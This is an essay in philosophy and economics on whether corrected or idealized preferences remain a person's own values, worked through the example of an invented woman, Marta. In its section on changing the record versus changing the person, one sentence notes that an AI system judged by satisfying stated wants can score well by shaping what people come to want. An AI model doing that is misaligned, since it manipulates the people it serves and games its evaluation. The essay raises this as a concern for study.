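# When reconstructed or edited preferences still count as a person's values, or as human values

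## Preferences, values and the ways they get edited

Several fields work with a corrected version of what people want. Welfare economists rank policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but often try to remove the effects of bad reasoning from those preferences first. Moral philosophers ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts, and some think the answer determines what is good for her. In AI research, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed guiding a powerful AI by humanity's extrapolated volition, his term for what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were closer to who they wish to be.

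People want things because of false beliefs, and they want things that conflict. Some want others to suffer, and some have stopped wanting what nobody would let them have. A government or machine that gave people whatever they asked for would serve many of them badly, which is the motive for correcting their preferences. But a correction replaces what a person wanted with something she may never have thought of. This raises the question of whether the replacement is still hers and, when everyone's preferences are corrected, whether the result counts as "human values", a phrase whose meaning is itself disputed.

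### Marta

Six wishes of one invented person, Marta, cover most of the difficulties.

- She wants a herbal remedy, because she wrongly believes that it cures her illness.
- She smokes, and wishes she did not want to.
- She wants to see a former partner ruined, and does not regret wanting it.
- She wants a grave beside her husband's, so that their souls will reunite.
- She says she never wanted to study music. When she was a girl, adults told her that she could not.
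- She is indifferent between living with a bad back and having an operation that carries an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death.

Few people would treat all six alike. A doctor is doing her job when she tells Marta that the remedy does nothing, but probably not when she tells Marta that there are no souls.

### Preference, desire and value

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person shows in her choices or states outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) adds that the ranking is subjective, meaning that it reflects how she rates the options, not necessarily which is better. Logicians write A ≻ B when she prefers A to B, and A ∼ B when she is indifferent, as Marta is between the operation and life with a bad back. Suppose death has a value of 0 and full health a value of 1. If Marta weighs outcomes by their probabilities,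 as expected utility theory assumes, the operation is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85 to her. Since she is indifferent, life with a bad back must also be worth 0.85 to her.

Ordinary speech uses "prefer" more loosely. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four meanings. When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys the beef more. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which she chooses. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it better. The fourth meaning, as in "racial preferences", is giving someone an advantage. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a judgment that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant.

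What a person prefers can depend on how "preference" is defined. Marta buys cigarettes, so judged by her choices she prefers smoking, but in her considered judgment she may well rank not smoking higher. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Under that definition, Marta has no other preference to recover. Most economists did not adopt his definition.

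A desire is a state that inclines someone to get or do something. Unlike a preference, it need not compare anything, and a person can have it without judging its object good. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, gives two examples. A squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that is outweighed. More often, a person sees some good in what she desires but desires it more strongly than she values it.

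Watson's description of two men who abstain from sex suggests a test for telling these situations apart. One man has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he grants that sex has some value. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man believes he is giving up something good, while the second believes he loses nothing. The same test applies to Marta. If she would see giving up her cigarette after dinner as the loss of something good, she values smoking a little and her health more. If she would see no loss in it, she only has a craving.

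A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and treats as a standard for her choices. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would set out, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with an articulate conception of the good, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. He also distinguishes valuing something from having attitudes instilled by upbringing. Someone may recoil from divorce out of habit, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. Similarly, when Marta says of the music "I never wanted to," she may be judging what suits her, or she may still be influenced by the adults' verdict, and we cannot tell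 which from her words alone.

A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Marta's wish not to want cigarettes is one. A wish not to smoke is different, because she might have it only because tobacco is expensive and not mind the craving. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order desires central to his account of what it is to be a person, but they do not always express a value. Watson repeats Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious about addiction, without wanting to act on the craving.

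Preferences and values are still connected. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but should not replace it as the goal. Marta's preference for the remedy is good evidence that she values her health but very poor evidence that she values herbs. Methods that collect preferences in bulk easily miss the values behind them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, for treating every rating the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

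### Reconstructing, removing, restating

Reconstruction means working out what a person would want under stated conditions, without changing her, so a historian could do it for someone long dead. The conditions usually improve on her real situation, and philosophers then call the process idealization. Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks what she would prefer after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on metaethics, lists further conditions from the literature, including vivid imagination, consistency, willpower and the removal of attitudes the person does not endorse.

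The remedy is the easy case because new information about it can reverse a person's preference without changing how she rates the outcomes or the bother of taking it. Suppose Marta rates a cure at 10, staying ill at 0 and the bother of taking the remedy at −1, and thinks it raises her chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. Taking it is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to her, and going without is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she learns that the remedy does nothing, taking it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 and going without is still worth 2, so with the same ratings she now prefers to go without.

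Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model generalizes the point. It holds fixed how the agent rates each fully described way the world might be, and lets new information change only the probabilities. Once she accepts a proposition A, the utility of any prospect X becomes the old utility of A and X together: U<sub>A</sub>(X) = U(A ∩ X). Hardly anyone objects to this kind of change, because it leaves her basic evaluations alone, but few of Marta's other wishes change this way.

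Preference purification is a procedure economists use to correct preferences for errors of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticizes it. The economist treats decisions that are inconsistent with the standard assumptions about rational choice as mistakes, then reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on if nothing had distorted her reasoning. In Marta's case, an economist might suspect that she gives the 15% chance of death more weight than 15%. The operation would then have seemed to her worth less than 0.85, and since she rated the bad back as equal to the operation, the economist would enter a lower figure for the back too.

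Laundering removes preferences on moral grounds, even if the person has made no mistake. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from an old problem for utilitarians. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, a sadist's pleasure counts on the same terms as a starving person's meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights that protect them from such preferences. Goodin thinks this is premature and would first see whether we can clean up the preferences themselves. Marta's wish to see her former partner ruined is an obvious candidate for laundering, but idealization might not remove it. One case in *On the limits of idealized values* is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail and wishes she did not. A procedure that drops whatever a person disowns would remove Harriet's desire but not Marta's.

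Laundering can also remove preferences that aren't spiteful. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses political, moral and altruistic preferences under the same heading as antisocial ones. Altruistic preferences are included because, if a planner counts everyone's wishes for other people's good fortune, people with many well-wishers count for more than people with none.

Reformulation restates a value in new terms after the belief or concept it rested on is gone. Suppose Marta stops believing in souls. Her wish for the grave rested on a false belief, as her wish for the remedy did. But the remedy was only a means to health, and health remains as the end by which to judge any substitute. With the grave, the belief in souls is part of the description of what she wanted. In Jeffrey's model, her preference now depends on how she rates a soulless world in which she lies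 beside her husband against one in which she lies elsewhere, and she may never have rated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection can fill in exactly one way from gaps that it could fill in several. If reflection could fill Marta's gap in several ways, then "to stay near him", "to keep a promise" and "it no longer matters" are all open to her, and whoever picks one for her is doing more than reporting a preference she already has.

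### The record and the person

Someone can correct one of Marta's preferences either by changing Marta herself or by changing the record, meaning the survey, file or calculation that represents her when others make decisions.

| Marta's wish | A change in the record | A change in Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy | A clinic notes that she wants whatever treats her illness | A doctor explains that the remedy does nothing |
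| Smoking | A survey enters her as someone who would rather not smoke | She takes a drug that ends the craving |
| The partner's ruin | A planner gives the wish no weight | A therapist works on her until the wish is gone |
| The grave | An executor writes "wishes to lie near her husband" | A friend argues her out of believing in souls, and she finds a new reason for the same grave |
| Music | A researcher counts her among those who missed a chance | A teacher gives her lessons and she comes to love it |
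| The back | An economist lowers the 0.85 | A statistician gives her a better feel for what 15% means |

Marta can protest if her preferences are recorded wrongly, but if the preferences themselves are changed for the worse, she may no longer want to. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will be glad afterwards that he did, but this is weak evidence that the change was an improvement, because the book would have made him glad either way.

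The distinction matters most to anyone whose goal is to satisfy preferences. Watson points out that one can get rid of a desire by satisfying it or by eliminating it in another way, such as with tranquilizers or cold showers. A planner who counts only unsatisfied desires has no reason to prefer satisfying them to eliminating them in other ways. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems. If a system is judged by whether people get what they say they want, it can score well by shaping what they come to want.

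It also matters who makes the change and whether Marta agrees to it. When she takes the drug to curb her craving, she is choosing to change her own preference. If her employer put it in her coffee, the effect on the craving would be the same, but someone else would have made the change without her consent. People rarely consent to changes in the record of their preferences. Marta may agree to answer a survey about her back and never learn that an economist adjusted her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that when outsiders decide which of a person's preferences belong to the core of her welfare, they will find it hard to avoid paternalism.

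### Ownership, authority, description

Disputes about corrected preferences often conflate three questions: whether the resulting value is the person's own (ownership), whether it should guide what anyone does (authority), and whether others can call it the person's own without misleading people (description). These questions can have different answers.

Marta endorses her wish to see her former partner ruined, and on some accounts that makes it as fully hers as any wish could be. It does not follow that a city council should help her. If the council leaves the wish out and acts on a list of her other preferences, everything on the list is still hers, and the list may be a good guide to policy. But publishing it as "what Marta wants" would mislead any reader who did not know about the deletion.

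Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't mistaken to want it, since chocolate is pleasant and the wish makes sense given every reason the child can grasp. The parent can overrule the wish without pretending that the child would, deep down, prefer a balanced diet. Infante and colleagues contrast this with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's defense of "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people's choices, as making people better off "as judged by themselves". In the critics' view, that phrase makes the paternalism easier to accept, because the planner now seems to be carrying out the person's own judgment. It therefore matters whether the phrase is accurate, whether or not the nudge does any good.

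In the remedy example, Marta does not want the standard treatment today, but she might well want it if she knew the facts. If she is unconscious, her doctor has good reason to act on that hypothetical preference. If she is awake and refusing, most people would say that he needs her consent, however confident he is about what she would want if she were better informed. The same reconstructed preference therefore has less authority when she can refuse. *On the limits of idealized values* raises a more general doubt and concludes that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them.

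Whether a desire is someone's own is also a separate question from whether she is to blame for it or chose it. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's work, suggests that a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. By that standard, Marta's craving might be hers even though she didn't choose it and wants to be rid of it. By Frankfurt's own standard, which depends on what she wants to want, the craving would probably not be hers.

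The music is the case where authority depends least on the other two. A town could offer free lessons to women of Marta's age because it thinks music is good for people, or because it regrets having shut them out. Neither reason requires claiming that she secretly wanted to play all along, which she denies.

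## What a person would want if fully informed

A doctor treating Marta may be guided by what she would want if she knew the facts. Some philosophers think that something is good for her because she would want it if she knew the facts.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable in itself for a person if and only if she would favor it after a suitable idealization, and it is valuable *because* she would. "Favor" can mean desire, endorse or care about, depending on the version.

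Idealizing subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because she would want them if fully informed. An opponent could agree that she would want them but reject the "because". If friendship is good whatever Marta thinks of it, a fully informed Marta would know that, and her attitudes would match the truth without making it true. For idealizing subjectivists, even if all informed people wanted the same things, those things would be good because informed people wanted them. This seems to make the view respect Marta's ownership of her values, since her good is supposed to come from her own attitudes, however much they have improved.

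Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes three changes of mind that make the view attractive. A thirsty man learns that his glass holds poison and no longer wants to drink. Someone who wants to see a man hanged learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case the later desire seems better than the earlier one, apparently because of the new information. Information can also give someone a new desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, and that eating some would be good for him even though he currently has no wish to.

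### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or arise from a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at moments when they bear on what she wants, and nobody praises, scolds or rewards her.

Under Brandt's test, each time Marta reached for her herbs, she would picture the patients who took them and stayed ill. Her desire for the herbs would presumably fade, because she only wanted them as a cure. Her craving for cigarettes might not fade, since she already knows what smoking does. If the craving persisted however often she pictured a diseased lung, it would pass the test even though she wishes it gone.

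A fully informed person also has different needs from an ignorant one. In an essay comparing these theories with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to go to a movie. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look.

Peter Railton avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. In his 1986 definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.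 Similarly, a Marta-Plus would not need to ask a doctor about herbs but would want Marta to ask one.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argues that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we could. As Sobel points out, Lewis requires only an accurate power of imagination, not knowledge of every true proposition about the thing. Marta's cigarettes would fail this test if, after imagining life with and without them, she still wished she didn't want them. So Lewis and Brandt could disagree about her smoking.

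They would not disagree about the remedy. She wanted it only as a means to health, so a leaflet could correct her choice as well as a perfect imagination could. The remedy is therefore weak evidence for or against these theories. They go beyond ordinary good advice only when philosophers apply them to things that people want for their own sake, and the problems with them begin there.

### Comparing lives

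Suppose Marta wonders whether her life would have been better with music in it. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the standpoint that people imagine would settle the question as a "birds-eye" view of all of one's possible lives that includes how each would look to the person living it.

Sobel had argued a year earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that nobody could occupy this standpoint. Reports about the lives would not be enough, because a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them. In the serial model, the informed Marta lives her possible lives one after another and compares them at the end. But each life changes how she experiences the next. Sobel's example is first kisses: once Marta has had a few, she can no longer find out what another would be like as her first.

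The amnesia model is meant to fix this. Marta forgets each life before she begins the next, and all the memories return at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out Sobel's two objections to it. When the memories return, Marta remembers forty years as a cellist and forty years as a nun, and recalling the cellist's life alongside the nun's may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a mind that calmly absorbed thousands of lives might be so unlike Marta's that we could learn nothing about her good from its preferences. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that full information removes limits that help make us capable of valuing things as we do.

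Sobel also fears that the informed Marta, having known far better lives, would conclude that the actual Marta is better off dead, just as a person might think this about her own future after severe brain damage. A fairly good answer is that the informed Marta reaches this verdict because she measures the actual Marta's life as a loss compared with her own. If she instead compared the actual Marta's possible lives with one another, and could predict how much pleasure a modest improvement would bring the actual Marta, she would not have to judge them all worse than death.

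Even if a fully informed Marta is possible, there may be more than one. Marta sees things differently at thirty and at sixty, so she has a different informed self at each age, and the two may give conflicting advice. Choosing one age looks arbitrary. Combining the two selves' advice requires a common scale for their preferences, which is as hard to find within one life as between two people.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. Many versions of Marta, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. None of them has to remember every life, which avoids the problems with amnesia. But no member can compare her own life with all the others, and if most paths end in madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think these faults might be unacceptable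 in a definition of value but tolerable in a method for finding out roughly what someone values. That seems right, but it means the parliament gives up the original view's aim of defining value, because a method for estimating what Marta values needs a separate account of what would make the estimate correct.

Rosati doubts that an independent adviser makes sense. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't give a person new tastes. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

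Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser might care about other things. To grasp how much Marta's bluntness hurts her friends, the adviser has to empathize with them. If Marta has no such empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information view by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation. If Marta already wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser is helping her toward something she wants. The defense doesn't help if she has no such wish. Norlin proposes lowering the standard, so that "full information" means everything a person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept such a view. This would remove the need for an impossible adviser, but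 facts that Marta cannot take in would then have no bearing on what is good for her.

### Which desires would emerge

Loeb and David Velleman were among the critics who saw no way to give anyone a perfect forecast of all her options. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Velleman criticized the idea of vividly representing the facts, because the same facts can be represented in different ways and people may respond differently to each.

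A surgeon could tell Marta that her risk of death is 15%, show her a hundred faces with fifteen crossed out, or show her a film of one patient's funeral. All three might be accurate. If she would accept the operation after hearing the number but refuse it after seeing the film, there is no single answer to what she would want after vivid exposure to the facts. Presenting all three doesn't obviously help, because the last one she sees might have the strongest effect.

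Information can also change a person's desires without giving her a reason to change them. In Loeb's examples, the facts bear on something the person already cared about, such as staying alive, punishing only the guilty or earning a living. But a close-up film of the surgery might just disgust Marta and put her off an operation she would sleep through. Brandt's test treats both changes alike, because its only criterion is which desires would survive. A defender could limit the test to relevant facts, but would then need an account of relevance. For a subjectivist, relevance depends on what Marta values, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

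### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should idealize at all. In his example, a person who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery, because there is a correct time and a charged watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, charging the battery could not make the watch more accurate.

Subjectivists think that desires make things good. Enoch concludes that they have no justification for idealizing those desires, since there is no independent truth for improved desires to track. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that it is good for Loeb's thirsty man to drink poison because he wants to. Idealizing gives them better verdicts, but only by adjusting the procedure until it matches what they already believed was good.

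Another reason for idealizing, which Enoch finds in Lewis, is that we already do something similar. When we are unsure whether an option is good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do so because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us find them. He allows subjectivists one way to avoid this objection, which is to admit that everyday thinking about value is confused and offer idealized desire as a replacement. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories in roughly this way.

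Sobel's own answer is that people can be right or wrong about what each option would really be like. He compares idealization to a careful ice cream test. The testers cleanse people's palates between flavors and vary the order so that each person responds to the actual taste. They can run the test blind, since nobody needs to know in advance which flavor should win. Similarly, someone who wants an option because she misunderstands it wants what she falsely imagines it to be. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

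*Normative Reasons* defends idealization by comparing value with color. Even if being yellow is just a matter of looking yellow to people, there is nothing suspicious about specifying that they have healthy eyes and are looking in daylight. Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders have both overlooked how many roles idealization can play. He argues that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The dispute continues, with Reitsma (2026) arguing in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* for a simpler subjectivism against an account built on an idealized agent.

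Sobel gives subjectivists a good reason to want accurate information about the options. It is a weaker reason for the other conditions philosophers add, such as calm, empathy and coherence, unless these also help a person see what an option is like. Sobel says informed desires are more genuinely *for* their objects and are what we ordinarily mean by what someone "really wants". Isaiah Berlin thought this way of speaking gave rulers an excuse for coercion. Sobel's answer also shows less than it may seem to about whether informed desires are the person's own, because someone may lack a desire for pineapple even if that desire would perfectly fit what pineapple is like.

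Sobel would say that the person's disposition to like pineapple connects her to it closely enough. Railton wanted an account on which nobody's good is "intolerably alienating" to her, and Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* likewise suggests that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Sobel thinks a parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" meets this condition, because the child's own tastes will decide. Travelers ask locals about restaurants without feeling threatened by the tastes they themselves would have if better informed. These examples are persuasive, but in all of them the person stays much the same while she learns.

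### Carlsmith's three ways to fix the procedure

Carlsmith starts with a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot reserved for its goals. We could make Clippy more knowledgeable and check that the slot still held the same goal. People have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and conflicting wants. If they had one, we could read their values from it without idealizing them. For an idealizing subjectivist, a person's values are whatever the idealizing procedure produces from that tangle, so we can't test the procedure by checking whether it preserved her values. Yet some procedures are clearly wrong, since enough rewiring could make anyone want to eat bricks. *On the limits of idealized values* examines three ways to pick the right procedure.

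The first option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, and full information is the most promising candidate. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

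By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with his informed self if he went through the same process. But that agreement is as uninformative as the approval of an altruist whom the hypothetical novel has turned into an egoist. Carlsmith compares the case to deciding whether to euthanize a dog. Few people would think they should consult a vastly more intelligent being that used to be the dog. When the informed self is this unfamiliar, Carlsmith has little reason to call its values his just because it began as him.

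The novel also poses a problem for whoever designs the procedure. If full information includes the experience of reading every book, it includes reading this one. A designer who leaves the novel out has already decided that egoism would be a corruption, which is a value judgment the procedure was supposed to supply. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a machine that produces intense bliss and convinces its users that nothing matters more than time in the machine.

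One possible test is to reject any influence that could have persuaded people of anything at all, such as a hypnotic pattern of pixels. This test would arguably also reject people's attachment to their hometowns, which we don't consider fake even though they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The novel would still pass the test if it persuades people by what it says.

What a fully informed person would want may depend on the order in which they learned things. Suppose the importance Marta gives to music, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5, and each powerful experience moves it halfway toward one end. A great concert moves it toward 1, and a winter among unemployed musicians moves it toward 0. If the concert comes first, it goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If the winter comes first, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The same two experiences leave her on opposite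 sides of the midpoint, depending on their order.

In Jeffrey's model, learning changes only the probabilities, so the order in which Marta learns facts cannot affect her conclusions. A prospect X ends up with the value U(A ∩ B ∩ X) whether she learns A and then B or B and then A. If the order does affect her conclusions, something other than her beliefs has changed.

Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. Philosophers often say that we should bring our principles and our judgments about cases into balance, but they disagree about how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In physics, we could ask which balance leads to the truth more often, but subjectivists think there is no independent truth about value, so it is hard for them to say what would make one balance better than another. Carlsmith asks why philosophers recommend choosing when calm rather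 than when emotional, and any answer has to rely on a value judgment.

The second way is to choose the procedure based on the person's actual attitudes. We would use calm reflection and vivid imagination because Marta trusts them. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about everything else, and her preference may depend on trivial things such as the weather. This option also gives her views about procedure authority over all her other desires, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why they should have it. If her preferred method implied that she should give up something she cherished, she might reasonably take that as evidence against the method. Some people would also choose badly. They might endorse a procedure that permanently fixed their present beliefs before they had learned much.

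We might object that such people would choose differently if they were better informed. The third way is therefore to use the procedure that a person's idealized self would choose. But we would already need a procedure to decide which idealized self to use. We would have the same problem if we tried to choose a voting system by adopting whichever one would win under the best system, because we would first need to know which system is best.

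Carlsmith thinks it is far too easy for a procedure to meet the minimal requirement that people who have gone through it approve of it. Suppose a procedure leaves Marta caring only about paperclips. She then has every reason to approve of it, because she can see that it led her to pursue paperclips, which she now considers the right thing to do. Brainwashing meets this requirement as easily as careful reflection does.

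Adding supervisors doesn't settle what Marta values. Ten copies of her could think for a thousand years, taking no step that ten other copies would reject after a thousand years of checking. But a hundred more copies could check the checkers, and others could check the hundred. If her values are defined as whatever the best procedure would conclude, and every procedure can be improved, then there is no best procedure to define them.

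Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that all reasonable procedures may lead to roughly the same place, which nobody has shown to be true or false. The second is that perhaps we should tolerate some vagueness, as we do with baldness. Few of Carlsmith's plausible ideal selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can be confident that doing either would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. One reader of the essay proposed improving people in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. Carlsmith agreed that this was a sensible way to decide whom to trust. It avoids jumping straight to galaxy Joe, though a person could still reach him through steps that each seemed reasonable.

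### Letting the actual person choose

A subjectivist can also accept that a person has many ideal selves and let her choose among them, as someone might appoint a trustee. On this proposal, Marta should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do, and the chosen self is the one she would pick if she knew about them all. All of them are fully informed and coherent, so none has a better claim than the others until she picks one. Like a trustee, the chosen self uses its own judgment about her interests rather than simply carrying out her current wishes.

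The ideal selves could vote instead, perhaps by ranking the options and giving each one points based on its rank. But Marta could never work out the result. She might also have little reason to care about it, since the voters might support the same option for incompatible reasons. Subjectivists wanted a person's reasons to be able to motivate her, and the trustee model is more likely to achieve that.

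On this view, the actual Marta can make the final decision, even though her ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealizing, because idealization has already removed the badly informed and incoherent options. The remaining lives are all rationally acceptable, and letting her choose among them gives her some ownership of the result. She need not choose the ideal self most like her present one. She might see herself as a cellist and realize that this was what she had been looking for.

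This improves on a procedure that ignores her, but it still faces the old difficulties. To survey all her ideal selves, Marta would need something like the bird's-eye view that Sobel and Rosati think nobody can have. The proposal also needs a definite fact about which self she would choose. If her choice would depend on what she ate for breakfast or which candidate she met first, the indeterminacy remains.

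The choice is also hypothetical. Marta would pick one of her ideal selves if she could see them all, but she has not actually picked one. Carlsmith insists more firmly on actual choice. One of his friends worried about having an idealized self who might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. This protects ownership better than the trustee model does, but it gives up the original ambition of explaining what is valuable for a person by what she would want after idealization. If she is free to reject those wants, they are advice and cannot be what makes something valuable for her.

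### From correcting means to replacing ends

Donald Hubin offers subjectivists a more modest position, which Sobel discusses. It keeps the things a person actually wants for their own sake and uses information only to find better ways of getting them. If she is disappointed when she gets something, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. Marta's remedy fits this description, and even the ice cream test does, because all along the taster wanted a flavor she would enjoy.

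Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism gets much of its appeal from cases in which a person is mistaken about the means to what they want. He thinks only one of the eight examples he uses to introduce the view is straightforwardly of this kind: Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. By contrast, Betty passionately supports a cause but would drop it if she knew that she was trying to impress a friend. Denny is about to buy a grand piano and already knows that the money could save several lives. He would give it away if he imagined those lives vividly, because he would come to care more about what he already knew.

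The same advice can correct a mistake about means or lead a person to a new end, depending on what she already wants. If Marta wants a pleasant way to spend her evenings, telling her that she would enjoy the cello corrects a mistake about means. If she has no such aim, but years of lessons would make her care about music for its own sake, the lessons would give her a new end. They might be good for her, but it would be wrong to say that she had wanted this all along.

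Correcting a person's mistake is easily confused with changing her values. Suppose Marta wants her former partner ruined because she believes he stole her savings, and then learns that the bank lost them. If she wanted only to see the thief punished, her wish disappears for a reason she already accepted. Now suppose that he did steal the money, and that an idealized Marta has experienced his ruin as he would, including his shame, and can no longer wish it on him. She may be a better person than the actual Marta. But the actual Marta still wants him ruined, and she was not mistaken about what he did or what his ruin would mean for him.

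## Telling a person's values from her errors

Nobody can observe what an idealized Marta would want. Behavioral welfare economists, who try to judge what is good for people who reason imperfectly, usually start from what the actual Marta chooses. When they purify her preferences, they treat each choice as a true preference plus an error, estimate the error and subtract it.

A shopkeeper can correct for a faulty scale by testing it with a known weight. If a 10-kilo weight reads as 12 kilos, she knows to take 2 kilos off. An economist doesn't already know the strength of any of Marta's preferences, so he has to estimate her error from a theory of how people go wrong.

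### Correcting Marta's answer

When Marta says that the operation and the bad back are equally good, she is answering what health economists call a standard gamble. Researchers use such answers to calculate quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year in a worse state usually as a fraction of 1. If Marta follows expected utility theory, a year with her bad back counts as 0.85.

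Researchers can also ask how many years of life someone would give up to be healthy, a method called the time trade-off. A person who finds six healthy years as good as ten years in severe pain gives a year in severe pain a weight of 0.6. If people followed expected utility theory and valued every year of life equally, the two methods would agree, but the gamble typically produces higher weights. *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports weights of 0.706 from the gamble and 0.605 from the trade-off for a state that includes moderate trouble walking and slight pain. Something besides how bad people find the state must be affecting their answers.

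Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, suggested a way to remove the distortion. They kept expected utility theory as the standard for what people should choose, but interpreted people's answers using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. In prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

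Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both tendencies. They had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure sums of money. Their formula for the weight people give to a probability p of a gain is

w<sup>+</sup>(p) = p<sup>γ</sup> / (p<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

where the median student had a γ of 0.61. The formula for losses, w<sup>−</sup>, is the same with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The median student also weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. For example, the students typically wanted a chance to win about $202 before they would accept an equal chance of losing $100.

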